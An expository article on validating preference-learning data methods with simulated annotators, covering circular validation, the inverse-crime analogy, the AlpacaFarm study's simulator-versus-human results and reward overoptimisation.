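# Simulated annotators as validation for alignment data methods, and the problem of circularity

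## What it means to test a data method with simulated annotators

Developers of chat assistants adjust a language model after its initial training so that its answers suit the people who will read them. Much of that adjustment uses preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label that records which one an annotator (or rater) preferred. Developers collect these comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) adds a practical reason, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

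A data method is a procedure for collecting such pairs, choosing which of them to label, or filtering out bad ones. The direct way to test one is to train a model on the data and ask people whether its answers have improved. Many researchers instead use a simulated annotator, which is a model or scripted rule that supplies judgements in place of a person. This makes experiments cheap, but when the same model supplies both the training labels and the final score, a high score may show only that the method fits that model.

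### From prompts to a trained model

The data pipeline starts from a set of prompts and a language model that can already follow instructions. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and the researcher chooses which ones to pair. One simple rule, which Lambert describes for the UltraFeedback dataset, pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. An annotator labels each pair, and a filter drops pairs that look mislabelled or uninformative.

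What remains goes into training by one of two routes. The older route fits a reward model, a model that gives each response a numerical score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

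Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It scores a response y to prompt x by comparing the language model in training, π, with a frozen copy of itself, π_ref. The score is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), the log of how many times more probable the response has become, multiplied by a constant β. Training on the same loss with this score raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Both methods therefore assume that annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes.

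The last step is to score the trained model, usually by its win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers its response to a reference response. The judge may be a person or an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score or compare responses). The agreement rate is a separate measure, the share of items on which two annotators, human or simulated, give the same label. Agreement rates are harder to interpret because people also disagree with each other. If each of two annotators independently picks the better response with probability 0.75, they agree on 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of pairs. A simulator that agrees with one person 65% of the time may therefore agree with that person about as often as a second person would.

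### Why researchers use a model in a person's place

A model can replace a person at several points in this process. It can rate candidate responses before they are paired, label the pairs, determine which labels the filter keeps, and judge the final comparison. The reward model also stands in for human raters, who could not rate every response that reinforcement learning produces.

The most obvious reason to use simulated annotators is cost. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, one piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, labeling 10,000 pairs costs at least $10,000 with humans and under $100 with a model. Simulated annotators are also faster. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), a study of how search engines are tested, points out that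 human assessors need coordination, training and time, while a language model returns labels almost immediately.

Simulated annotators also make experiments easier to repeat, because a later team can use the same annotator. A scripted rule can be rerun with exactly the same results, but an LLM judge is less consistent. When *Who Judges Matters* (2026) presented each pair of responses in both orders to a panel of open-weight judges, the winner changed with the order in 55.4% of cases.

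One reason to simulate annotators is that the experimenter can know the true preferences, which is impossible with a crowd of human annotators. The experimenter may use a fixed reward model, called an oracle or gold reward model, and treat its preferences as the true ones. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) did this with a preference model built on Llama 3 8B and trained on about 700,000 pairs. A simpler version uses a formula instead of a language model as judge. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a study of decision-making agents, drew its labels from the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a reward that the agent never saw.

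None of these advantages makes the labels correct. *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, a position paper by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), lists four assumptions behind LLM judges: that they can act as proxies for people, that they are capable evaluators, that they scale, and that they save money. Evidence that they scale and save money is not evidence that they can act as proxies for people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't reduce bias, so a large simulated experiment looks more conclusive than it is.

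### Three claims that one test may be said to support

Suppose a researcher reports that a new filtering method, tested with a simulated annotator, raised the win rate from 50% to 60%. A reader could draw any of three conclusions, each of which needs different evidence: that the code works and the method recovers a known preference, that the method beats its rivals, or that people will prefer the resulting model.

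Simulated annotators are the right way to test whether a method can recover a preference, and people would be a poor substitute, because the experimenter chose the simulator's preference and can compare it with what the method recovers. A method that fails this test has a bug or too little data, and the experimenter can learn that without a human study.

A test with simulated annotators supports the claim that method A beats method B only if the methods would rank in the same order with human annotators. *Synthetic Data* (2022), a survey of artificial datasets, separates two uses of such data: estimating how well a model will perform on real data, and finding out whether models rank in the same order on artificial and real data. The second can succeed where the first fails, since a simulator may overrate every method by the same amount, but whether it does has to be measured. Researchers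 have measured this on simulated robots, where a person or a scripted teacher compares short clips of behaviour. *Preference Transformer* (2023) found that rival methods did better on some easy tasks with a scripted teacher than with real people, and warned that evaluation on scripted teachers "can generate misleading information". *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) repeated its own comparison with scripted labels. Its proposed method and one baseline performed much as they had with human labels, while another baseline, PT+CQL, dropped sharply. The proposed method led on average with both kinds of label, but the scripted results alone would have made PT+CQL look much worse than it did with human labels.

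Most readers care about the claim that people will prefer the result, and papers usually support it with an agreement check. *PanicToCalm* (2025), a typical example, trained a counselling assistant for panic attacks using GPT-4o to simulate preferences. Three experts judged 50 of the simulator's pairs, and their majority vote matched the simulator on 88%. With 50 pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 76% to 94%, and the experts agreed only moderately among themselves. Chehbouni and colleagues call this kind of argument convergent validity, meaning that a measure counts as valid because it correlates with another that people already accept. The check is reasonable evidence about the pairs the experts saw, but a method is meant to produce a model whose responses differ from those pairs.

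### Degrees of circular validation

Circular validation is a test whose labels or scores come from a source that the method was built on or fitted to. Dietz and colleagues give an extreme example from search. If the top ten results from BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents, are defined as the relevant ones, BM25 scores perfectly, but nobody would accept the result. Less extreme cases are harder to see, and *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on a system for grading written reports, notes that they can arise by accident, through a shared underlying model or merely a similar prompt.

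Validation is most circular when the same model labels the training pairs and scores the outcome. Any quirk in its preferences enters the training data, passes into the trained model, and raises that model's score. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) measured a close analogue of this effect with synthetic records. Classifiers trained and tested on data from the same generator appeared to perform better than they did on real data, because the generator's errors were in both the training and test sets. Using test data from a separately trained generator reduced this inflation.

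Using a different model from the same family as the labelling model reduces the circularity only somewhat. *Who Judges Matters* tested whether judges give more support to models of their own family by holding the candidate fixed and comparing judges. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mostly measures which models are good (the correlation with a standard ability score was 0.95). All four families showed a positive lift for their own models, between 0.034 and 0.084. These lifts are small, but so are many published differences between data methods. Research on preference leakage traces a related effect through training data.

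Using a judge from an unrelated company may not remove the circularity, because unrelated models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more errors, even across companies and architectures. When one model graded the others, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and underrated stronger ones. Preference judgements have no answer key, so the exact figures do not carry over, but a judge can still favour a model whose mistakes it shares.

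Pooling judges helps less than their number suggests when their errors are correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation ρ between the errors of jurors from the same model family at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 juries on one benchmark. By the standard formula for correlated votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), nine jurors at ρ = 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent ones. Mixing families did not by itself make the jurors' errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and another kind of automated judge agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. However, *DoGMaTiQ* withstood a probe for circularity when it combined a judge from a different family with explicit grounding in source documents. Using a judge from a different family therefore seems worthwhile, but it does not by itself show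 that a validation is free of circularity.

In the loosest connection, the simulator and the learner share no model, and may share only assumptions about how people choose. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning behaviour from preferences, generates its simulated teachers' labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, and most methods that it tests fit a Bradley–Terry model. Because a perfectly rational teacher is unrealistic, the benchmark also includes teachers that weight the end of a clip too heavily and teachers that flip their answer with a fixed probability. These teachers match the learners' assumptions somewhat less closely. Untaught people also depart from such formulas to some degree. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught volunteers to choose according to the formula that the learner assumed, and their choices fitted it significantly better than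 those of an untaught group. The teaching also improved the learned rewards for one of the two formulas, but results for the other stayed comparatively poor.

In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue more broadly that a model's judgement cannot justify other judgements of the same kind, even if a better model does the judging. They present this as a theorem about systems that treat model outputs as observations, without experimental support. The argument seems right for a closed loop, where no new observations enter. But by their own definition, new observations strengthen a justification, and a label from a person is a new observation. Read this way, the argument is an objection only to simulators that nobody has checked against human labels.

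### The inverse crime

Physicists encountered the problem of shared assumptions decades earlier, in work on inverse problems. An inverse problem involves inferring causes from measurements, such as the shape of an object from the waves it scatters. Researchers often test their solvers on synthetic measurements. In a 1992 textbook, David Colton and Rainer Kress used the term "inverse crime" for producing those measurements with the same model that the solver uses. Wirgin (2004), in *The inverse crime*, defines it as using "the same (or very nearly the same) theoretical ingredients" to create the data and to invert them. Fitting a reward model is also an inverse problem, in which the measurements are choices and the hidden cause is r. Testing a Bradley–Terry learner on Bradley–Terry labels is therefore an inverse crime, and the shared model makes r easier to recover.

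Colton and Kress wanted the data to come from a solver with no connection to the one under test. Wirgin argued that the inverse crime, using the same model to generate the data and to interpret it, need not always be avoided. In his main example, a wave strikes a flat mirror at unknown position φ, and the solver must find φ from the reflection. Even when the models match, the equations admit every position φ + nπ/k, where k is the wavenumber and n is any whole number. The matched test therefore exposes a real ambiguity. It also suggests measuring at a second frequency to resolve it, since only the true position stays the same when the frequency changes. Similarly, a matched simulation of preference learning would show that comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the scores.

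Wirgin also shows that a solver assuming a straight line, given data from a curve, returns an answer whose error grows with the curvature. He treats this as a reason against using unconnected models. But it is a reason to use them when testing how a method will perform outside the laboratory, because real data may not fit the solver's model, and the mismatched test gives some idea of the resulting error. In *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of imaging the body through electrodes on the skin, Lionheart sensibly treats recovery under the same model as a first check on the program and asks for an independent model in the simulations that follow. The practice continues in *AdjointFlow* (2026), which trained its solver on wave data from one numerical scheme and tested it on data from coarser schemes, which differed by up to 10%.

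Another defence is that comparisons between methods remain valid even when absolute scores do not. Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) made this argument in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks*, under the heading "Are we committing the inverse crime?" They had trained the same network with several error measures on images that they had blurred and shrunk themselves, then tested it on images degraded in the same way. They argued that changing the blur should hurt every version alike, and checked this on the task of sharpening low-resolution images by widening the blur from 3 pixels to 5. On a similarity index where 1 is perfect, their proposed measure fell from 0.9829 to 0.9752 and stayed first. The two standard measures fell from 0.9826 to 0.9744 and from 0.9816 to 0.9748, so they changed places. The gaps are tiny, and the top measure stayed the same. Still, the defence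 rests on the empirical assumption that the simulator's errors affect all the methods equally, and a data method can easily violate it.

### An invented example with two methods

The numbers in this example are made up. Let Q be the quality of a response and L a stylistic trait, such as length or a confident tone. The simulator scores a response as Q + 0.5L. People score it as Q − 0.2L, so they mildly dislike the trait that raises the simulator's score. Method A produces a model whose responses gain 0.4 in Q over the baseline. Method B produces one whose responses gain 0.1 in Q and 1.0 in L over the baseline. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these score gains into win rates over the baseline.

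| Method | Gain in Q | Gain in L | Score gain, simulator | Win rate, simulator | Score gain, people | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.4 | 60% |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 65% | −0.1 | 48% |

The simulator ranks method B above method A, but people prefer A and find B slightly worse than using no method. The simulator overstates B's lead over A by 0.7 times the difference in L between the two methods, so its ranking would have been correct if both methods had changed L equally.

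Suppose the researcher had first checked the simulator against people on the existing data, where paired responses never differed in L by more than 0.1. Assume for simplicity that each annotator always picks the response with the higher score. The simulator and people then disagree only when the difference in Q is between −0.5 and +0.2 times the difference in L, a window at most 0.07 wide. If differences in Q are spread evenly between −1 and 1, at most 3.5% of pairs fall in that window, so the check would find agreement of at least 96.5%. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same pool would give about the same figure. But for pairs that differ in L by 1.0, the window is 0.7 wide and agreement drops to 65%. The comparison between method B and the baseline, with differences of 0.1 in Q and 1.0 in L, falls inside this wider window, so the simulator and people disagree on it.

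B was likely to end up there. A method that keeps whatever the simulator scores highly will tend to raise L, because L earns points, and this moves the model away from the region where anyone checked the simulator. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* describes the same weakness in search, where researchers validate judges on older systems and then use them to rank newer ones built differently.

Real preference models also have style biases of this sort. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models on several of them and found that the models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. But simulators can also match people on style, as *AlpacaFarm* (2023) reported for length and the use of lists. Whether a simulator agrees with people about a given method depends on what the method changed. This can be tested with a human-grounded check, which collects new human judgements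 of the method's outputs. In the example, 100 human comparisons of method B with the baseline would estimate its win rate to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to tell 48% from 65%.

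## AlpacaFarm: a simulator checked against human training data

A hundred human comparisons can show whether people like one method's output. Testing whether a simulator ranks several methods as people would costs more, because it requires human training labels as well as human scores. *AlpacaFarm*, a 2023 Stanford study, included both. It trained and scored a set of methods in simulation, then repeated the process for most of them with crowdworkers. Much of the current practice of developing preference-learning methods on LLM annotators goes back to this study, and later papers cite it as evidence that the practice works.

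### How the simulator works

Every method started from SFT 10k, a LLaMA 7B model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT, or training on example answers) on 10,000 instructions. The researchers sampled pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions and collected one set of labels from crowdworkers and another from the simulator.

The simulator is a pool of 13 annotators, each consisting of a prompt given to one of three OpenAI models. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older model. The prompts differ in format and in the worked examples they contain, and one GPT-4 prompt calls for long responses while another calls for short ones. The models sample their answers with some randomness, so the same prompt can return different labels for the same pair. The researchers also shuffled the order of the two responses, because the models tended to pick whichever came first.

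For training, the simulator then flips 25% of the labels at random by replacing half of them with coin tosses. This also halves the cost, since the models don't label those pairs. If the pool would pick response A with probability p, the training label favours A with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so an 80:20 preference becomes 65:35. The more popular response stays ahead, so a learner with unlimited labels would recover the same preferences. But every preference moves halfway towards an even split, and a learner needs at least four times as many labels to measure a gap half the size. The 10,000 noisy labels are therefore worth at most 2,500 labels from the same pool without flips.

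Scoring uses the pool without the flips. It compares each trained model's responses with Davinci003's on 805 instructions and reports the win rate.

The crowdworkers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers tested 34 candidates on 25 questions and kept 16 who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. They later dropped one whose labels matched GPT-4's only about half the time, as guesses would. Removing a guesser is sensible, but GPT-4 was the simulator's main model, so its labels had a small influence on which people the simulator was compared with. Labelling the training pairs cost about $3,000 with people and would cost about $60 with the simulator. Scoring one model with people cost $242.

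### Agreement on single labels

The pool matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, and a held-out crowdworker matched that vote on 66%. By this measure the simulator is about as good as one more crowdworker, which is a meaningful result but a fairly low standard.

To see how low, suppose that all pairs are equally hard and that each crowdworker independently picks the more popular response with the same probability. A 66% match with a three-person majority then implies a probability of about 74%. An annotator who always picked the more popular response would match the majority on 83% of pairs. If half of the pairs were toss-ups instead, that figure would drop to 72%. Toss-ups probably account for some of the disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of text coding, found that language models agreed with people much less on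 texts that also divided the human coders. Under either assumption, though, the simulator could match the majority 65% of the time and still have preferences that people don't share.

A second measurement in *AlpacaFarm* supports the same conclusion. The majority vote of four simulated labels differed from the majority vote of four human labels on 38% of pairs, which the researchers describe as low bias. Under the two assumptions above, a second group of four crowdworkers would have differed from the first on 28% to 30% of pairs, so ordinary human noise accounts for most of the 38%, but perhaps not all of it.

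### The ranking of methods

The main test compared complete pipelines. In the simulated pipeline, the simulator labelled the training pairs and scored the result. In the human pipeline, crowdworkers did both. Six of the models that the team trained have scores from both pipelines:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common algorithm for reinforcement learning against a reward model.
- Best-of-1024 draws 1,024 responses from the starting model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.
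- Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on responses selected in that way.
- Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred response in each pair.
- SFT 10k and SFT 52k use example answers only, and no preference labels.

| Method | Win rate, simulated pipeline | Rank | Win rate, human pipeline | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 1 | 55.1% | 1 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 2 | 50.7% | 2 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 3 | 45.7% | 3 |
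| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 4 | 40.7% | 5 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 5 | 44.3% | 4 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 6 | 37.9% | 6 |

Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a method's two ranks and n is the number of methods. Only the two SFT models swap ranks, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/210 = 0.943. This is the 0.94 the researchers report for the models they trained.

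The correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, since only 6 of the 720 possible orders would give one this high. But an estimate from six ranks is imprecise. One more swap of neighbours would have lowered the correlation to 0.89, and the usual approximation, which is rough for so few points, gives a 95% interval from about 0.56 to 0.99. The SFT models are also identical in both pipelines, because they use no preference labels, so they test the simulator only as a judge. The other four methods, which learn from preferences, kept their order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But they were far apart, with at least 4.4 points between neighbours in the human pipeline, so the result is weak evidence that the simulator can rank two data methods that differ by a point or two.

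The better-known figure of 0.98 comes from adding GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the base LLaMA 7B model. (The ten systems with both scores give 1 − 24/990 = 0.976.) In simulation, these four models score between 11% and 79%, so almost any judge would rank most of them correctly. None of them was trained on simulated labels, so they add no evidence about simulated training.

The simulator also influenced which methods were tested with people. Two more methods, Quark and binary reward conditioning, did badly in development, and AlpacaFarm did not include them in the human evaluation. DPO tied with PPO in simulation at 46.8% but has no human score. If the simulator had wrongly rejected a good method, this design would not have revealed it.

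One of the two rank reversals among the ten systems, between SFT 10k and SFT 52k, may be noise. SFT 10k was ahead by 3.6 points in the human evaluation and behind by 2.5 in the simulated one, with a standard error of about 2.4 points on each difference.

The reversal between PPO and ChatGPT is harder to dismiss. In simulation ChatGPT led by 61.4% to 46.8%, while with people PPO led by 55.1% to 52.9%. PPO's lead with people is within the margin of error, but ChatGPT's 14.6-point lead in simulation is not, so ChatGPT appears much better than PPO in simulation and roughly equal to it with people. The researchers suspect that length caused the difference, because they had asked ChatGPT for short responses and people liked long ones. But the simulated annotators liked long responses about as much, so length alone doesn't explain why ChatGPT did so much better with them.

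Self-preference may be part of the answer. The researchers found that simulated annotators favour outputs from their own model, and four of the 13 annotators in the pool use ChatGPT. The pool rated ChatGPT 8.5 points higher and GPT-4 9.2 points higher than people did, and rated SFT 10k 7.6 points lower. Self-preference would produce this pattern, but so would crowdworkers overlooking factual errors in weaker models' answers.

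Absolute scores carried over from simulated to human annotators less well than ranks did. PPO lost to the reference model, Davinci003, in simulation but beat it with human annotators. A researcher with only the simulated results would have concluded that none of these training methods matched Davinci003.

### Why a more consistent simulator misled

*AlpacaFarm*'s most important finding concerns overoptimisation, in which a model's proxy score keeps rising while its real quality falls. The researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels, then optimised against it increasingly hard by running PPO for more steps or choosing among more candidates. With human labels and human judges, win rates rose to a peak and then fell, and the noisy simulator reproduced this pattern.

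A single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce the human results. When it both supplied the labels and judged the results, win rates kept rising, and best-of-1024 ranked well ahead of PPO, whereas people ranked PPO higher. With people, choosing among 1,024 candidates was no better than choosing among 16, as both won about 51% of the time. Someone who relied on the single prompt would have used 64 times as much computation on every answer without improving the human win rate.

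An agreement check would not have revealed this, because the single prompt matched the human majority about as often as the pool did. The best single prompt reached 68%. They differed in variability, which the researchers measured as the share of labels that disagree with the majority of three other labels from the same source. Variability was 0.35 for crowdworkers and 0.10 for the GPT-4 prompt. For the pool of 13, it was 0.26 without flips and 0.43 with them.

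Variability matters because inconsistent labels leave the reward model with errors. A single consistent prompt is easy to imitate, so the reward model's scores stay close to the prompt's own preferences, even for unusual responses. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) shows some of the errors that inconsistent labels cause. It trained reward models on a public preference dataset after swapping some labels at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses for one reward model; for a larger one, this took 33%. The reward model also fell back on length as the labels became less informative. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, at which point the labels contained no information.

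Optimisation then selects the responses that the reward model scores highest. The top scorer among a few candidates is usually a good response, but the top scorer among a thousand is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates. People don't share the reward model's errors, so the win rate measured by human judges starts to fall. In the GPT-4 experiment, the reward model had few such errors to exploit, and the test was circular because the same prompt supplied the labels and judged the results.

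The researchers then tested the two sources of variability separately. The pool of 13 annotators without flips showed no overoptimisation. Random flips accounted for most of the effect, even when added to the single GPT-4 prompt. The researchers tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that produced overoptimisation. Because they tuned the simulator to match the human curve, the match is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been.

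The reported variances suggest that 25% is also too high. If all pairs are equally hard, flipping 25% of labels should raise the pool's variability from 0.26 to 0.43, exactly the measured value. By the same calculation, flipping about 12% would have matched the crowdworkers' 0.35. Flipping 17.5% should give about 0.39, already more than the human figure, but it produced no overoptimisation, so inconsistent labels are probably not the only reason that optimisation against the human-trained reward model went wrong. The researchers say only that variability is part of the explanation.

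Another likely cause of overoptimisation is a reward model too simple for the preferences it has to learn. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained small reward models on labels from a much larger one, which was itself trained on the crowdworkers' data from *AlpacaFarm*. They had to counter overoptimisation both with 25% of the labels flipped and with none flipped. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained a small reward model on GPT-4's labels for the same instruction data and used a larger reward model to judge the results, and PPO overoptimised there too. GPT-4's labels therefore do not prevent the problem, and the smooth curve in the single-prompt experiment may be largely due to its circular scoring.

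*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) independently supports the link between bad labels and overoptimisation. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt used DPO to train models on school mathematics problems with known answers. They compared labels from a small, error-prone model, labels that were always right, and an equal mixture. A weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model gave better results with perfect labels, but with the small model's labels it made the trained model worse, and only a strong penalty allowed any improvement. The small model's errors were systematic, so the link does not depend on random label noise.

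People disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes, but the simulator flips labels at the same rate for every pair. These flips turn a unanimous preference into a 75:25 split and leave an even split unchanged, so they add the most noise where people agree most. This may not matter much for comparing PPO with expert iteration, but it matters a good deal for a method that tries to find unclear pairs in order to label or discard them, because in this simulator the clear pairs are noisy too.

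More recent models still vary less than people. *TaP* (2025) tested annotators on 300 prompts and found that language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of labels, while people agreed with each other on nearly 80%. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, likewise concludes that language models' judgements show less disagreement than people's.

### Ranking methods and training models

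AlpacaFarm also tested whether a model trained on simulated labels would do well with human judges without being retrained on human labels. Crowdworkers compared the outputs of three PPO models with those of Davinci003. The model trained on human labels won 55% of comparisons, and the one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%. The one trained on the noisy simulator's labels won 43%, slightly less than the 44% for SFT 10k, the model from which all three started.

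So the simulator that best reproduced the behaviour of human data was the worst source of training labels. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A simulator used to rank methods has to present the same difficulties as human labels, including a flawed reward model that gives worse results when optimised too far. Deliberate errors in the labels help reproduce those difficulties, but labels for training a good model should contain as much correct information as possible.

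Noise explains why the noisy simulator's model did worse than the GPT-4 prompt's model, but not why the same model did so well in simulation, because the scoring pool had no flips. That result must come from a difference between what the pool rewards and what people want.

A later paper makes the comparison clearer. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, took the PPO model that the Stanford team had trained on human labels and scored it with the automatic evaluation. The scores can now be set side by side:

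| Model | Automatic win rate | Win rate with people |
|---|---|---|
| SFT 10k, the starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| PPO trained on noisy simulated labels | 46.8% | 43% |
| PPO trained on human labels | 48.5% | 55.1% |

PPO on simulated labels improved the starting model by 10 points on the automatic score but made it about one point worse on the human score, a change too small to distinguish from zero. Training on human labels instead of simulated ones gave an advantage of only 1.7 points on the automatic score, compared with 12 points on the human score. The automatic figures come from two papers, and the second averaged over three runs, but differences in procedure are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A researcher who used this automatic judge to decide whether to buy human labels would have concluded that they made little difference.

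The same caution applies to newer comparisons that use a model as the judge. *RLTHF* (2025) trained models with DPO on either GPT-4o labels or human labels, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to score the models. On a dataset of assistant dialogues, the models trained on human labels scored 55.7%, against 49.2% for those trained on GPT-4o labels. On a dataset of summaries, the gap was only 60.2% to 59.2%. A model judge can evidently detect an advantage for human labels in some cases. The near-tie on summaries could mean that both kinds of label are equally good there, or that the judge's scores don't reflect what the human labels added, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

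None of this contradicts the rank correlation, which compares each pipeline's own models as scored by its own judge. PPO can be the best method in both pipelines even if the PPO model trained in simulation is no better than its starting point. The researchers therefore recommend using the noisy simulator to choose a method, then training a model with that method on human labels before release.

### Limits of the study

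The ranking of methods carried over from simulated to human data, but the settings did not. PPO penalises drift from the starting model, and the researchers tuned the penalty's coefficient, β, separately in each pipeline. They chose 0.002 with simulated labels and 0.02 with human ones, and attributed the difference partly to the scale of the reward scores. Using the simulated setting on human data would have made the penalty ten times too weak, which invites overoptimisation. The 0.94 correlation therefore describes methods whose settings people had helped to adjust. At $242 per scored model, trying ten settings with human judges would have cost another $2,420.

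The researchers also assumed that the annotator would be much stronger than the model in training, as GPT-4 was compared with LLaMA 7B. Other simulations also use a stronger annotator. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) built its simulator on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained models with 9 billion parameters. The reasoning was that results are more likely to carry over to people if the simulator's choices are more complex than the learner can represent. The Stanford team acknowledges that developers of the most capable models have no stronger model to use as an annotator.

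The study's coverage was also limited. All the trained models started from LLaMA 7B, the instructions were simple and needed only one reply, and the human judgements came from 13 crowdworkers. The researchers checked their 805 test instructions against 200 real ones from users of a public demo, and win rates on the two sets correlated closely (r² = 0.97). The simulator scored both sets, so this result supports the choice of instructions but doesn't validate the simulator as a judge.

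### Later tests, and later citations

No one appears to have published a full replication of the study, with new human training labels and new human scorers, though some later papers have repeated parts of it.

Xu and colleagues trained several methods on both the human and the simulated labels from *AlpacaFarm*, but scored the results only with the automatic judge. With human labels, DPO scored 50.2%, PPO 48.5%, and their own method, Pairwise Cringe, 54.7%. With simulated labels, DPO and PPO tied at 46.8% and Pairwise Cringe scored 54.5%. Pairwise Cringe won with either set of labels, which is useful evidence about training labels. To support the scoring, they cite the original validation against people, but that validation didn't cover DPO or Pairwise Cringe. The automatic judge had also scored the human-trained PPO model 6.6 points lower than people did, a larger gap than Pairwise Cringe's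 6.2-point lead over PPO with human labels. The order is still right if the judge underrates both methods equally, but nobody has checked whether it does.

Ye and colleagues cite *AlpacaFarm* as a precedent for using small, error-prone models in place of unreliable people, but their annotator is weaker than the model in training, and the original study covered only stronger annotators. They also ran a check with people, recruiting workers to write example answers in one or two minutes and to compare responses in 30 to 60 seconds. They collected 1,000 comparisons per method in each of two rounds. The results most resembled the simulation with *reliable* comparisons, so hurried people judged better than the small models had, at least on ordinary instructions. The paper's main conclusion, that correcting the example answers works better than DPO, held with both kinds of annotator. However, GPT-4o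 scored the models in the human study, so people supplied only the training data.

Papers often cite AlpacaFarm for broader claims. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) cites it when saying that AI preferences could become an alternative to human ones. The study's closest evidence is the transfer test, in which models trained with the better of the two simulators scored five points lower than those trained on human labels, and models trained with the other showed no gain from training. *PRISM-X* (2026) lists AlpacaFarm among work that replaces people with simulated users, but also reports its own human comparison.

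The original study's largest gap is that crowdworkers scored only one method trained on the noisy simulator, PPO. Scoring the simulator-trained versions of best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME would have taken 2,415 more judgements and cost only about $726 at the study's prices. Those scores would have shown whether PPO's lost gain was specific to PPO or common to all the methods trained on the simulator.

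## The same items labelled by people and by models

AlpacaFarm's two pipelines trained different models, so the crowdworkers and the simulator often scored different responses. A difference in their scores could come from the labelling or from the responses. If people and models label the same items, any difference must come from the labelling.

### An experiment with 720 pairs

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) compares labels from people and models on 720 pairs of responses from a preference dataset released by Anthropic. The human annotators were 33 students on a graduate computer science course, who had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions to judge "quality". Two students labelled each pair, and each did so in two formats at different times. In one format they rated each response separately from 1 to 5. In the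 other they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said how large the difference was.

These students agreed only slightly more on comparisons than on ratings, although researchers usually collect comparisons on the assumption that people find them easier and agree on them more. Two students made the same choice on 59% of pairs when comparing directly, and on 54% when the researchers inferred the choice from ratings. Their kappa scores, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, were even closer, at 0.40 for comparisons and 0.38 for ratings.

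The students also disagreed with themselves. A student's direct choice matched the choice implied by their own ratings on only 60% of pairs. Most of the mismatches involved a "neither", but on 12% of pairs one method favoured A and the other favoured B. When two different students compared the same pair directly, one chose A and the other chose B on 19% of pairs.

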